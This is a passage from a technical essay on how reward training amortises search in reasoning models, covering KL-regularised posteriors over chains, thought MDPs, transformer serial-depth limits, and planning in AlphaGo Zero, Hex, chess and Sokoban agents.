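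### A worked example with four chains

Suppose that the base model can write only four chains. A and B end in the correct answer, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05. C and D end in wrong answers, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.25. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor for a correct chain is $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and the factor for a wrong one is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives $0.739$, $0.369$, $0.60$ and $0.25$, which sum to $Z\approx1.958$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.38, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.13. The chance of a correct answer rises from 15 to about 57 per cent.

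The table compares this policy with four others. Each score is the chance of a right answer minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model.

| Policy | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best policy for β = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Always A | −0.15 | 0.77 | 1 |
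| Always B | −0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty is so large that a perfectly accurate policy scores lower than the untrained model. At $\beta=0.1$ the best policy is right 99.97 per cent of the time and nearly matches the filtered base model, which writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

A remains twice as likely as B throughout, because both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If B were the faulty solution to the baker's problem, its probability would grow by the same factor as that of the sound one.

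For rewards of 1 or 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dymetman uses this to work out which $\beta$ gives a chosen success rate $\mu$, starting from a base success rate $P$:

$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For the policy to be right 90 per cent of the time, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same $\beta$ therefore changes a model far more on some questions than on others.

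### From whole chains to single steps

A reasoner chooses one step at a time, so it needs the posterior in the form of a rule for the next step. Let $S(K)$ be the chance that the base model, continuing from the knowledge state $K$, ends with a correct answer. In the limit of small $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid K)=p(a\mid K)\,\frac{S(T(K,a))}{S(K)}$$

The trained policy should multiply each step's base probability by the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. Suppose that chains A and C begin with the step $u$, and B and D with the step $v$. The base model succeeds 15 per cent of the time from the start, 14.3 per cent after $u$ (0.10 out of 0.70) and 16.7 per cent after $v$ (0.05 out of 0.30). The trained policy should therefore raise the probability of $v$ only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. After $u$, it should raise the probability of the step that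 leads to A much more, from 1/7 to 1.

$S(K)$ is also a value function, since it is the reward that the base model can expect from $K$ when nothing is discounted. It satisfies an equation like Bellman's, with an average over steps where Bellman has a maximum:

$$S(K)=\sum_a p(a\mid K)\,S(T(K,a))$$

"Control as inference", the framework that Millidge and colleagues use, treats working backwards from a goal as computing the probability of evidence, where the evidence is eventual success. It adds an imaginary variable to each step of a Markov decision process. This variable equals 1 when the step was optimal, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The framework is then used to infer which actions are likely if every step was optimal. A state's value is the logarithm of the probability that every step from that state onwards is optimal. Millidge and colleagues assume that all actions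 are equally likely beforehand, but for a language model, the base model provides much better prior probabilities.

A reasoner that knew the exact values of $S$ could avoid every step that cannot lead to a solution, so it would not need to search. But $S$ sums over all the ways a chain might continue, and their number grows exponentially with length. Monte Carlo tree search estimates such values by sampling afresh for each problem. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes the amortised alternative, which trains a network to predict a number for each problem. The loss is the squared difference between that number and the reward of one sampled solution. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean reward, so after training on many problems, one pass through the network approximates the whole sum. Policy-gradient training can skip this stage and change the probabilities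 of steps directly. Both methods do most of their sampling during training. *Proof Flow* (2024), which applies the idea to formal proofs, describes it as replacing run-time Monte Carlo sampling with training.

### Randomness separates planning from other probabilistic inference

Conditioning on success misleads a planner when outcomes depend partly on luck, because success is evidence about luck as well as actions. For example, someone who assumes that they will be rich next year and asks what they probably did to get there may conclude that they bought a lottery ticket. A planner must not treat good luck as something it can choose.

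Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found in *What type of inference is planning?* that earlier work had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Suppose a traveller has to take one of two ferries. Only one is running today, with equal probability for each, and a sign on the quay shows which.

| Kind of probabilistic inference | What it looks for | Best result for the traveller |
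|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori | The single most probable successful story, with actions and luck chosen together | 0.5 |
| Marginal maximum a posteriori | The fixed list of actions with the best overall chance | 0.5 |
| Planning | The best policy, which may react to what happens | 1 |

A further weakness of the first method is that it ignores how many ways an action can succeed. It would rank an action with one successful outcome of probability 0.4 above one with three successful outcomes of probability 0.3 each. A fourth method, marginal inference, adds up the results of all actions instead of choosing among them, so its total can exceed what any policy achieves.

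Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that all four maximise expressions that share a first term, which scores how well a distribution over states and actions fits the world and the rewards. They differ only in an entropy term, which measures how spread out the distribution is. For planning, this term includes uncertainty about the next state once the traveller has acted, but not about which action the traveller will take. Planning is therefore a distinct kind of probabilistic inference.

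In tests on 5,000 small random problems, the approximate planning method beat even exact versions of the other methods when the problems were highly random. When there was little randomness, the two exact maximising methods did better. In a fully deterministic world, both give the same best value as planning.

When a model only adds steps to its own text, each step determines the next state, so the simple posterior over chains is sound. It is less reliable for an agent that searches the web or operates other software, because the results can vary. The usual remedy is to hold the environment's transition probabilities fixed and update only the action probabilities. Reward training in a real environment already does this, because changing the policy changes the agent's actions but not the probabilities of their results.

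### How training can lose correct chains

In the last column of the table, where $\beta$ is zero, three very different policies tie for the highest score because any split of probability between A and B gets the full reward. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over such policies, so which one a model learns depends on the training process.

That process tends to favour whichever correct chain was most likely at the start. In the simplest case, one adjustable number per chain sets its probability. A starts out twice as likely as B, so the policy gradient at first raises A's number twice as fast. If the updates are small and follow the gradient exactly, A is four times as likely as B by the time half of all attempts are right, and 14 times as likely when 90 per cent are. With further training, B's share shrinks towards zero, even though B is also correct. But with a positive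 $\beta$, the optimum keeps the original ratio of two to one. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) analyses the same competition between two groups of correct answers to explain why the outputs of reward-trained language models become less varied.

Losing B does no harm if A always works. But a method the model rarely uses on one question may be the only one that works on another. A model that always tries the same method also gains little from a second attempt.

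Korbak and colleagues take this further, arguing that such training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their reasons are that maximising reward without the divergence term leads to collapse, and that other ways of matching a distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They were considering models trained on human preferences, where collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent. Their argument is weaker for reasoning, because a developer who mainly wants right answers can tolerate some collapse, and some developers do train without the divergence term.

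Keeping the term does not guarantee variety either, because a real network may be unable to represent $p_\beta$. Dymetman shows this with three-symbol strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings are valid, and the base model generates a valid one about 35 per cent of the time. The policy conditions only on the previous symbol, so its choice of the third symbol cannot depend directly on the first. It can still produce valid strings by repeating one symbol. It put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at $\beta=0.2$, and 97 per cent on 000 alone at $\beta=0.1$.

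A policy of the same limited kind could have stayed much closer to the filtered base model. Dymetman fitted one such policy to cover all nine valid strings, but only about 39 per cent of its outputs were valid, while the collapsed policy's outputs were almost always valid. A network this limited had to trade variety against accuracy.

### The amortisation gap

The derivation also gives the exact cost of an imperfect policy. Compared with the best possible score, a policy $\pi$ loses

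$$J(p_\beta)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

This is the amortisation gap for reasoning. Part of it arises when the network can't represent the right distribution, as in the experiment with strings, and part when training fails to find the best policy the network could represent. Dymetman found that training could collapse even when the policy could see all the earlier symbols and so could have matched the target exactly.

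The ideal policy multiplies base probabilities, so a chain with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. A chain with a probability of one in a million could become common in theory, but training has to sample it before it can reward it. At 16 attempts per visit to a question, a correct chain this rare would appear about once in 62,500 visits. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore such chains, calls them effectively inaccessible under the standard objective. The theory therefore supports the existing practice of training on problems that the base model sometimes solves.

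### Training a language model to sample hidden chains

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, tested the hidden-chain view directly. They write the probability of an answer $y$ as a sum over all the chains that might lead to it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

This helps when answering a question directly is hard but each intermediate step is easy. The method needs no verifier, because the reward for a chain is the probability that the language model itself gives to the full sequence of question, chain and known answer. It trains the model with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a form of reinforcement learning that aims to produce each chain with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary methods try to maximise reward.

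In a first experiment, a model prompted for random whole numbers from 0 to 100 strongly favoured some over others. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, trained it to give valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, because the reward is the same for every valid number and so doesn't favour an even spread. GFlowNet training made the distribution nearly uniform, cutting its divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. In a second experiment, on finding likely continuations of a sentence, the GFlowNet-trained model matched a search method that used five times as much computation at run time, and its sentences were more varied.

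The experiment closest to reasoning used sums such as 5 + 3 − 4, with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so the model had to work out which partial sums to request. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, and none had more than four numbers. All the methods used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
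|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

These differences are large, and the last column suggests that the model learned something about combining steps. But even the best method lost more than half of its accuracy when the sums grew from three numbers to five. PPO's poor result is weak evidence against ordinary reinforcement learning, because PPO found nonsense chains that the base model gave a high probability. Some of them did not use the calculator properly, and a verifier that checked the answers would have given many of them no reward.

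GFlowNet training was most useful when data were scarce. In classifying statements about films as fact or opinion, it reached 71.4 per cent accuracy with 10 labelled examples, against 64.3 for supervised training, but with 50 examples supervised training did slightly better. Hu and colleagues point out that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge without adding to that knowledge. More recent work, such as *GFlowRL* (2026), applies the same distribution-matching approach to larger models.

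### Plans, policies and the limits of generalisation

Millidge and colleagues divide algorithms not only into iterative and amortised ones but also by whether they produce a whole sequence of actions or only a rule for the next one:

| | Plan: a whole sequence of actions | Policy: a rule for the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative: optimise for the present situation | Most planning algorithms, which improve candidate sequences over several rounds | Some methods from control theory, which fit a simple rule around the present state |
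| Amortised: learn one function for all situations | Empty in 2020 | Policy gradients, Q-learning and most other model-free methods |

They suggested that amortised plans would resemble the fixed action patterns of animals, in which one trigger releases a whole sequence of movements. A reasoning model arguably fills the empty cell. It chooses each token with an amortised policy, but nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, so its distribution over whole chains is also an amortised distribution over plans.

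Millidge's essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* compares the limits of the two approaches. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem in front of it, while an amortised optimiser only becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. Its performance on unfamiliar problems depends entirely on how well the learned function generalises, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can generalise arbitrarily far.

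The essay illustrates this with the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a currently unsolved problem. The training data contain people's speculation about what such a book might say, but not the book itself, so a better model of the data would produce better imitations of the speculation.

This argument applies well to a base model but less well to reward training, where the model generates its own solutions and a verifier selects among them, so the successful chains need not resemble anything a person wrote. The essay also describes chain of thought as "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". In the derivation's terms, a reasoning model chooses steps with an amortised policy, then does further computation on the particular problem by carrying them out. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a month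 in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis and other results that no training text contained. Generalisation may still limit such systems, but it does not confine them to solutions that people have already found.

### When a learner will choose to think

The derivation so far assumes that the model writes a chain before answering, but it could instead answer at once. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't explain why the model should take steps that leave the world unchanged. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, by Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado, extends the process to cover the choice between writing a chain and answering immediately.

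A thought MDP adds three parts to an ordinary Markov decision process: a set $\mathcal{T}$ of thought states, a set $\mathcal{C}$ of thought actions, and a function $p_{\mathcal{T}}$ that determines which thought state follows a thought action. At each step, the agent is in an environment state $s$ and a thought state $\tau$, and takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes only $\tau$. It earns no reward and takes one time step, so it discounts all later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$. Hanna and Corrado also assume that thought actions have predictable effects, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward.

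Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy took an ordinary action only after $k$ thoughts, it could instead take that action immediately in the same environment state and avoid the discount $\gamma^k$, so it would not be optimal.

Thinking can still pay while a policy is imperfect. Policy iteration is a procedure that repeatedly computes the values of the current policy and then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values. It will choose a thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ when

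$$\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')>\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s',\tau)]\big)$$

It follows that $v_\pi(s,\tau')>v_\pi(s,\tau)$, the theorem Hanna and Corrado prove. The agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one.

For example, suppose the walker from the route-finding problem has two thought states: "distracted", in which the walker picks roads at random, and "focused", in which the walker takes the bridge to the station. With $\gamma=0.9$, starting from home is worth about 0.55 when distracted and 0.9 when focused. A distracted walker who stops to focus can expect $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, while one who heads for the bridge without focusing and then wanders at random can expect only 0.67. The first round of policy iteration therefore teaches the distracted walker to focus before leaving home, but also to go straight to the station from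 the bridge. In the second round, going directly to the bridge is therefore worth 0.9, and the walker no longer needs to stop and focus.

Thought is thus a way for the policy to reach abilities it already has. This explains why a randomly initialised agent would have little reason to think, since none of its thought states would lead to better behaviour. Once training has copied the policy's abilities into its immediate response, thought disappears, which is another case of amortisation.

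Hanna and Corrado then looked for this condition in language models. They gave 11 open models 1,000 problems that required adding several four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 7.2 per cent without the partial sums and from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent with them. Llama-2-7b, for example, went from 0 to 48.8 per cent. Every model was therefore more successful in the later thought state, as the theorem requires. But Hanna and Corrado supplied correct partial sums, so each model had only one addition left to do. The test didn't measure how often the models would have written these steps themselves.

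A second experiment trained an agent from start to finish on a five-by-five grid. The agent first learned to imitate a player that sometimes output the letter A and then went to the bottom right corner, and sometimes output B and then went to the top left. The letters had no effect on the grid. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. The pretrained agent learned this fastest when it could output the letters. A trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Agents without the pretraining never learned the task.

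A pretrained agent that could not output letters also learned eventually, but much more slowly. Hanna and Corrado found that a few moves in one direction could trigger its habit of continuing to that corner, so ordinary actions had taken the role of thoughts. The experiment is a tiny but concrete example of an agent learning to prompt itself from reward alone.

Reasoning models have come to write longer chains of thought, although the proof that optimal policies never think would imply that they should eventually stop writing them. One reason is that language-model training often does not discount later rewards, so a long chain does not reduce the reward. A deeper reason is that the proof assumes a policy can respond to each situation in any way, whereas a real network has to compute its response in a limited number of operations.

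### What a single pass cannot compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how many simple operations can follow one another in a single pass of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. Writing a token and reading it back allows another full pass, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens makes about a thousand times as many consecutive operations possible.

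Some problems seem to need this. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of rearrangements. Anyone can do it by updating the order after each entry, but no one knows how to get the final order in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the list. As *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size that use the ordinary logical operations plus majority votes. Most theorists believe that a larger class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$, contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and if it does, tracking the cups is one of them.

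Planning may be even harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result implying that, under widely believed conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows slowly with problem size cannot solve Markov decision processes in general. If so, no amount of training would let a fixed-depth network plan perfectly in a single pass for problems of every size.

Written steps remove this limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that $T$ written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with $T$ logical operations. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, the solvable problems are exactly those in the class P, which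 computer scientists treat as the problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently.

These theorems concern what happens as problems grow while the network stays the same. They don't show that any particular model fails on a list of 10 rearrangements, and thousands of consecutive operations allow some search within one pass. Several of the results also rest on unproven conjectures, though a few do not, such as a 2024 lower bound for multi-layer transformers that *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The conjectures may be settled soon. Aaronson reports that AI systems proved two major lower bounds in November 2026, one of which he had expected to be nearly as hard as proving that P differs from NP.

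The limit is on the number of consecutive operations, and writing readable text is only one way to get more of them. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews "looped" transformers, which feed their internal results back through the same layers. It cites a proof that they can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

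The five cups also show the difference between finding the right steps and carrying them out. Following the list involves no search, because the next step is always obvious, so a perfect policy has nothing to improve, but the solver still has to carry out every step. In the eight-stage problem, training could in principle replace hundreds of thousands of tries with one chain of eight correct steps. A network could also skip that chain and answer at once only if its layers can carry out the eight steps internally. On long enough serial problems they can't, so the network cannot represent the policy that answers without thinking, even though that policy is optimal in theory.

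## Experiments with game and puzzle agents

Games and puzzles allow a direct test of whether training a network can reduce the search it needs when choosing a move. Their rules are exact, so a program can simulate any move without error, and the outcome is clear. Researchers can also run the same trained network with and without search to measure how much it still depends on search.

### AlphaGo Zero: a policy trained to match a search

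AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it improved by playing against itself.

Its network takes a board position and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. It also returns a value $v$ that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

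1. In each position of a game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. The search follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$, where $U(s,a)$ is proportional to $p_a/(1+N(s,a))$, so it starts with moves that the network rates as likely. At a new position, the network's value replaces random play to the end of the game.
2. The program turns the visit counts into probabilities $\pi_a\propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$ and picks its move from them. A smaller $\tau$ favours the most visited move more strongly.
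3. When the game ends, the program records the result $z$, which is 1 or −1.
4. An update moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its value towards the result, by reducing

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The last term keeps the parameters small. Here $\pi$ is the search's distribution over moves and $p$ is the network's.

Suppose that the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the search visits them 200, 1,200 and 200 times. With $\tau=1$, the targets are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The middle term of the loss is 1.25 before training and would be 0.74, its minimum, if the network matched the targets exactly. The policy improved by this search would then improve the search in the next game, which would start by strongly favouring the second move and could use more of its simulations to look further ahead.

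The difference between 1.25 and 0.74 is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. Reward training with a penalty minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, from the policy to its target. The direction matters when a network can't match its target exactly. AlphaGo Zero's loss is very high if the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search often chooses, so minimising it discourages policies that drop good alternatives.

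After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Each program had five seconds per move, though one was the network by itself, which played without search.

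| Program | Search at run time | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, a similar program that also used human games | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

With a single pass and no search, the network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan had been two years earlier using search on 176 graphics processors. Search still added 2,130 Elo points, even though the network had been trained to match the search over 29 million games. One reason is that every improvement in the network also made the search stronger.

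AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that can cross the whole board, although human beginners learn them early. Silver and colleagues call this surprising, but it may be another case of the limit on consecutive operations. Each move in a ladder is obvious, but a player has to follow the chain to its end to find out who wins.

The same method soon spread to other games, starting with *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A later program, MuZero, learned its own model of the game instead of starting with the rules. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues removed planning from different parts of MuZero to see where it helped. They found that planning was most useful during training, where it supplied better targets for the policy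 and better games to learn from. Shallow searches did as well as more complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone did not produce strong generalisation. These results are consistent with a policy being able to learn most of what a search finds, except on hard problems.

### How much search a unit of training replaces

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between computing in training and at run time in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaGo Zero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the run-time search on the largest board from 1 position to 512. At a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in run-time compute, until the search had shrunk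 to a single position.

Jones had expected run-time search to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

We can use the exchange rate to work out when extra training is worth buying. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $R$ the cost of searching for one move, and $n$ the number of moves the program will ever play. Ten times as much training costs an extra $9C$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}nR$, so it pays for itself if the original search bill $nR$ would have been more than about 9.6 times $C$. If the same rate holds for smaller changes, $R$ is proportional to $C^{-1.18}$, because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. The total $C+nR$ is then lowest when

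$$C=1.18\,nR$$

Reaching a given strength therefore takes the least total compute when about 54 per cent goes to training and 46 per cent to search. The more games a program will play, the more training it should get and the less it should search on each move.

The rate at which strength rises with training probably differs between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) repeated part of the Hex work in Connect Four and Pentago, and found that strength rose significantly more slowly in those games.

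Chess gives the clearest example of moving nearly all the computation into training. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to score the legal moves in every position from 10 million games. It then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these roughly 15 billion scores. The transformer played the move with the best predicted score and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

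Stockfish searched every position to produce the training data, so this result doesn't show that chess can be learned without search. In a later version of the paper, the team concluded that a transformer can learn a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search, but that a perfect copy was not yet possible.

### Sokoban agents trained only by reward

In all these programs, people wrote the search algorithm. A separate question is whether a network can learn to plan from reward alone, with no search algorithm to use or copy.

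Experiments usually use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels using only rewards, mainly for placing boxes on targets and finishing levels. Their network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. Its design includes no search tree or simulation of the game.

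After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels. I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84 per cent. When the network was trained with four boxes and tested with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

Guez and colleagues compared a larger network on its own with a tree search guided by a small network on the hardest levels. The larger network solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes, while the tree search solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

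Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The agents saw nothing new while they waited, but their success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler memory network did not benefit. A fixed table of responses could not use the extra time, so something in the network must have been improving as it ran. This evidence is only behavioural, though, and an elaborate set of rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

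### Finding the plans and editing them

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of a network of this kind. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The first experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether a box would ever leave it and, if so, in which direction the next box to leave would go. The probes were right far more often than similar ones that were given only the board. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle, so the information must have come from the network. Together, the predictions for all the squares map the routes that the agent is about to follow.

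When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait, these maps became more accurate with each round of computation. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the agent's behaviour would change. They built levels where the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

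| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between runs, but the real patterns did better in every layer. The maps also emerged at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra time.

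These were simple levels designed for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard standard levels. Their probe for box movements could predict 90 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. Edits to the boxes' directions worked 49 per cent of the time on average. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when it was enough for at least one alternative direction to work without obviously trapping the box. If the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

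The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first few moves. Although every step slightly reduces its reward, it seems to have learned to do this to gain time for computation. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early ones. The theorem that optimal policies never think doesn't rule this out, since it leaves out the limits of real networks, and waiting is worth the lost reward if moving too early could make the level unsolvable.

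### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how the network plans. The network stores its plan in "path channels". Each channel is a grid with one number per square, and a high number means that a box (or the agent) will leave that square in the channel's direction.

The network starts paths next to boxes and targets. Learned weights then extend each path one square at a time, so that "right" at one square raises the number for "right" at the next. Other weights let a path turn a corner. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path that has run into them and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

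The weights that extend a path contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where each push takes a box. The network learned this from rewards, although its training method was model-free. It also tends to choose shorter routes without measuring their length, because a short path joins up sooner.

To check this account, the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels at a single step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they wiped the 37 other channels. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10×10 levels, then solved a 40×40 level.

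Researchers have disagreed about whether this process is search. Bush and colleagues thought it closely resembled a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they couldn't find where it stored such values. The mechanism found in 2025 supports Bush and colleagues on the main point. The network holds alternative partial routes and drops the ones that fail, although it has no separate score for each complete plan.

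*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) also reports look-ahead, in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that normally combines this network with a tree search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe of the network's activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Disrupting the activity at the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. This result is narrower than the Sokoban one because, as Bush and colleagues point out, the study did not test for a wider ability to plan.

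### The blurred line between direct and amortised systems

The Sokoban agent has features of both amortised and direct optimisation. Its policy comes entirely from training, which makes it amortised, but training has given it a search procedure as well as good responses. Like a direct optimiser, it works out a new plan for each puzzle, repairs the plan when it hits a wall, and does better with more time.

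A program can therefore look ahead even without a search algorithm. For instance, the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network alone measures how well it plays in one pass, but not whether it does this by recognising patterns or by following a few moves internally. The same applies to the point in Jones's experiment where run-time search has shrunk to a single position.

The agents' success with extra boxes and larger boards suggests that a learned procedure can also generalise further than a set of learned answers, which weakens the argument that amortised systems can't go far beyond their training data. But the procedure has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards by replacing its output stage, then tested it on simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however long it had to compute.

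### Transformers trained on written-out search

Another way to teach a network to search is to show it searches as text. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this with Searchformer, a transformer for mazes and Sokoban. They ran A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and recorded each state that it added to its search tree or removed from it. The transformer learned to write such a record, followed by the plan. They then trained it further on records it had generated itself that were shorter but still ended in an optimal plan. The final model found optimal solutions to 93.7 per cent of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than the A\* program it first learned from.

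Searchformer also did much better than transformers that learned to write the plan directly, even though those had 5 to 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much training data. Training on the steps of a search therefore helped more than training on many more finished plans. The further training amortised part of the search, since the model learned to skip some steps that A\* would have taken.

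*Stream of Search*, by Gandhi and colleagues (2024), used the number game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on written searches full of dead ends and backtracking solved about half of the test problems, while a model trained only on correct solutions solved about a quarter. After further training that rewarded success, the search-trained model also solved 36 per cent of the problems it had previously failed, including some that none of the hand-written search programs that generated its training data could solve.

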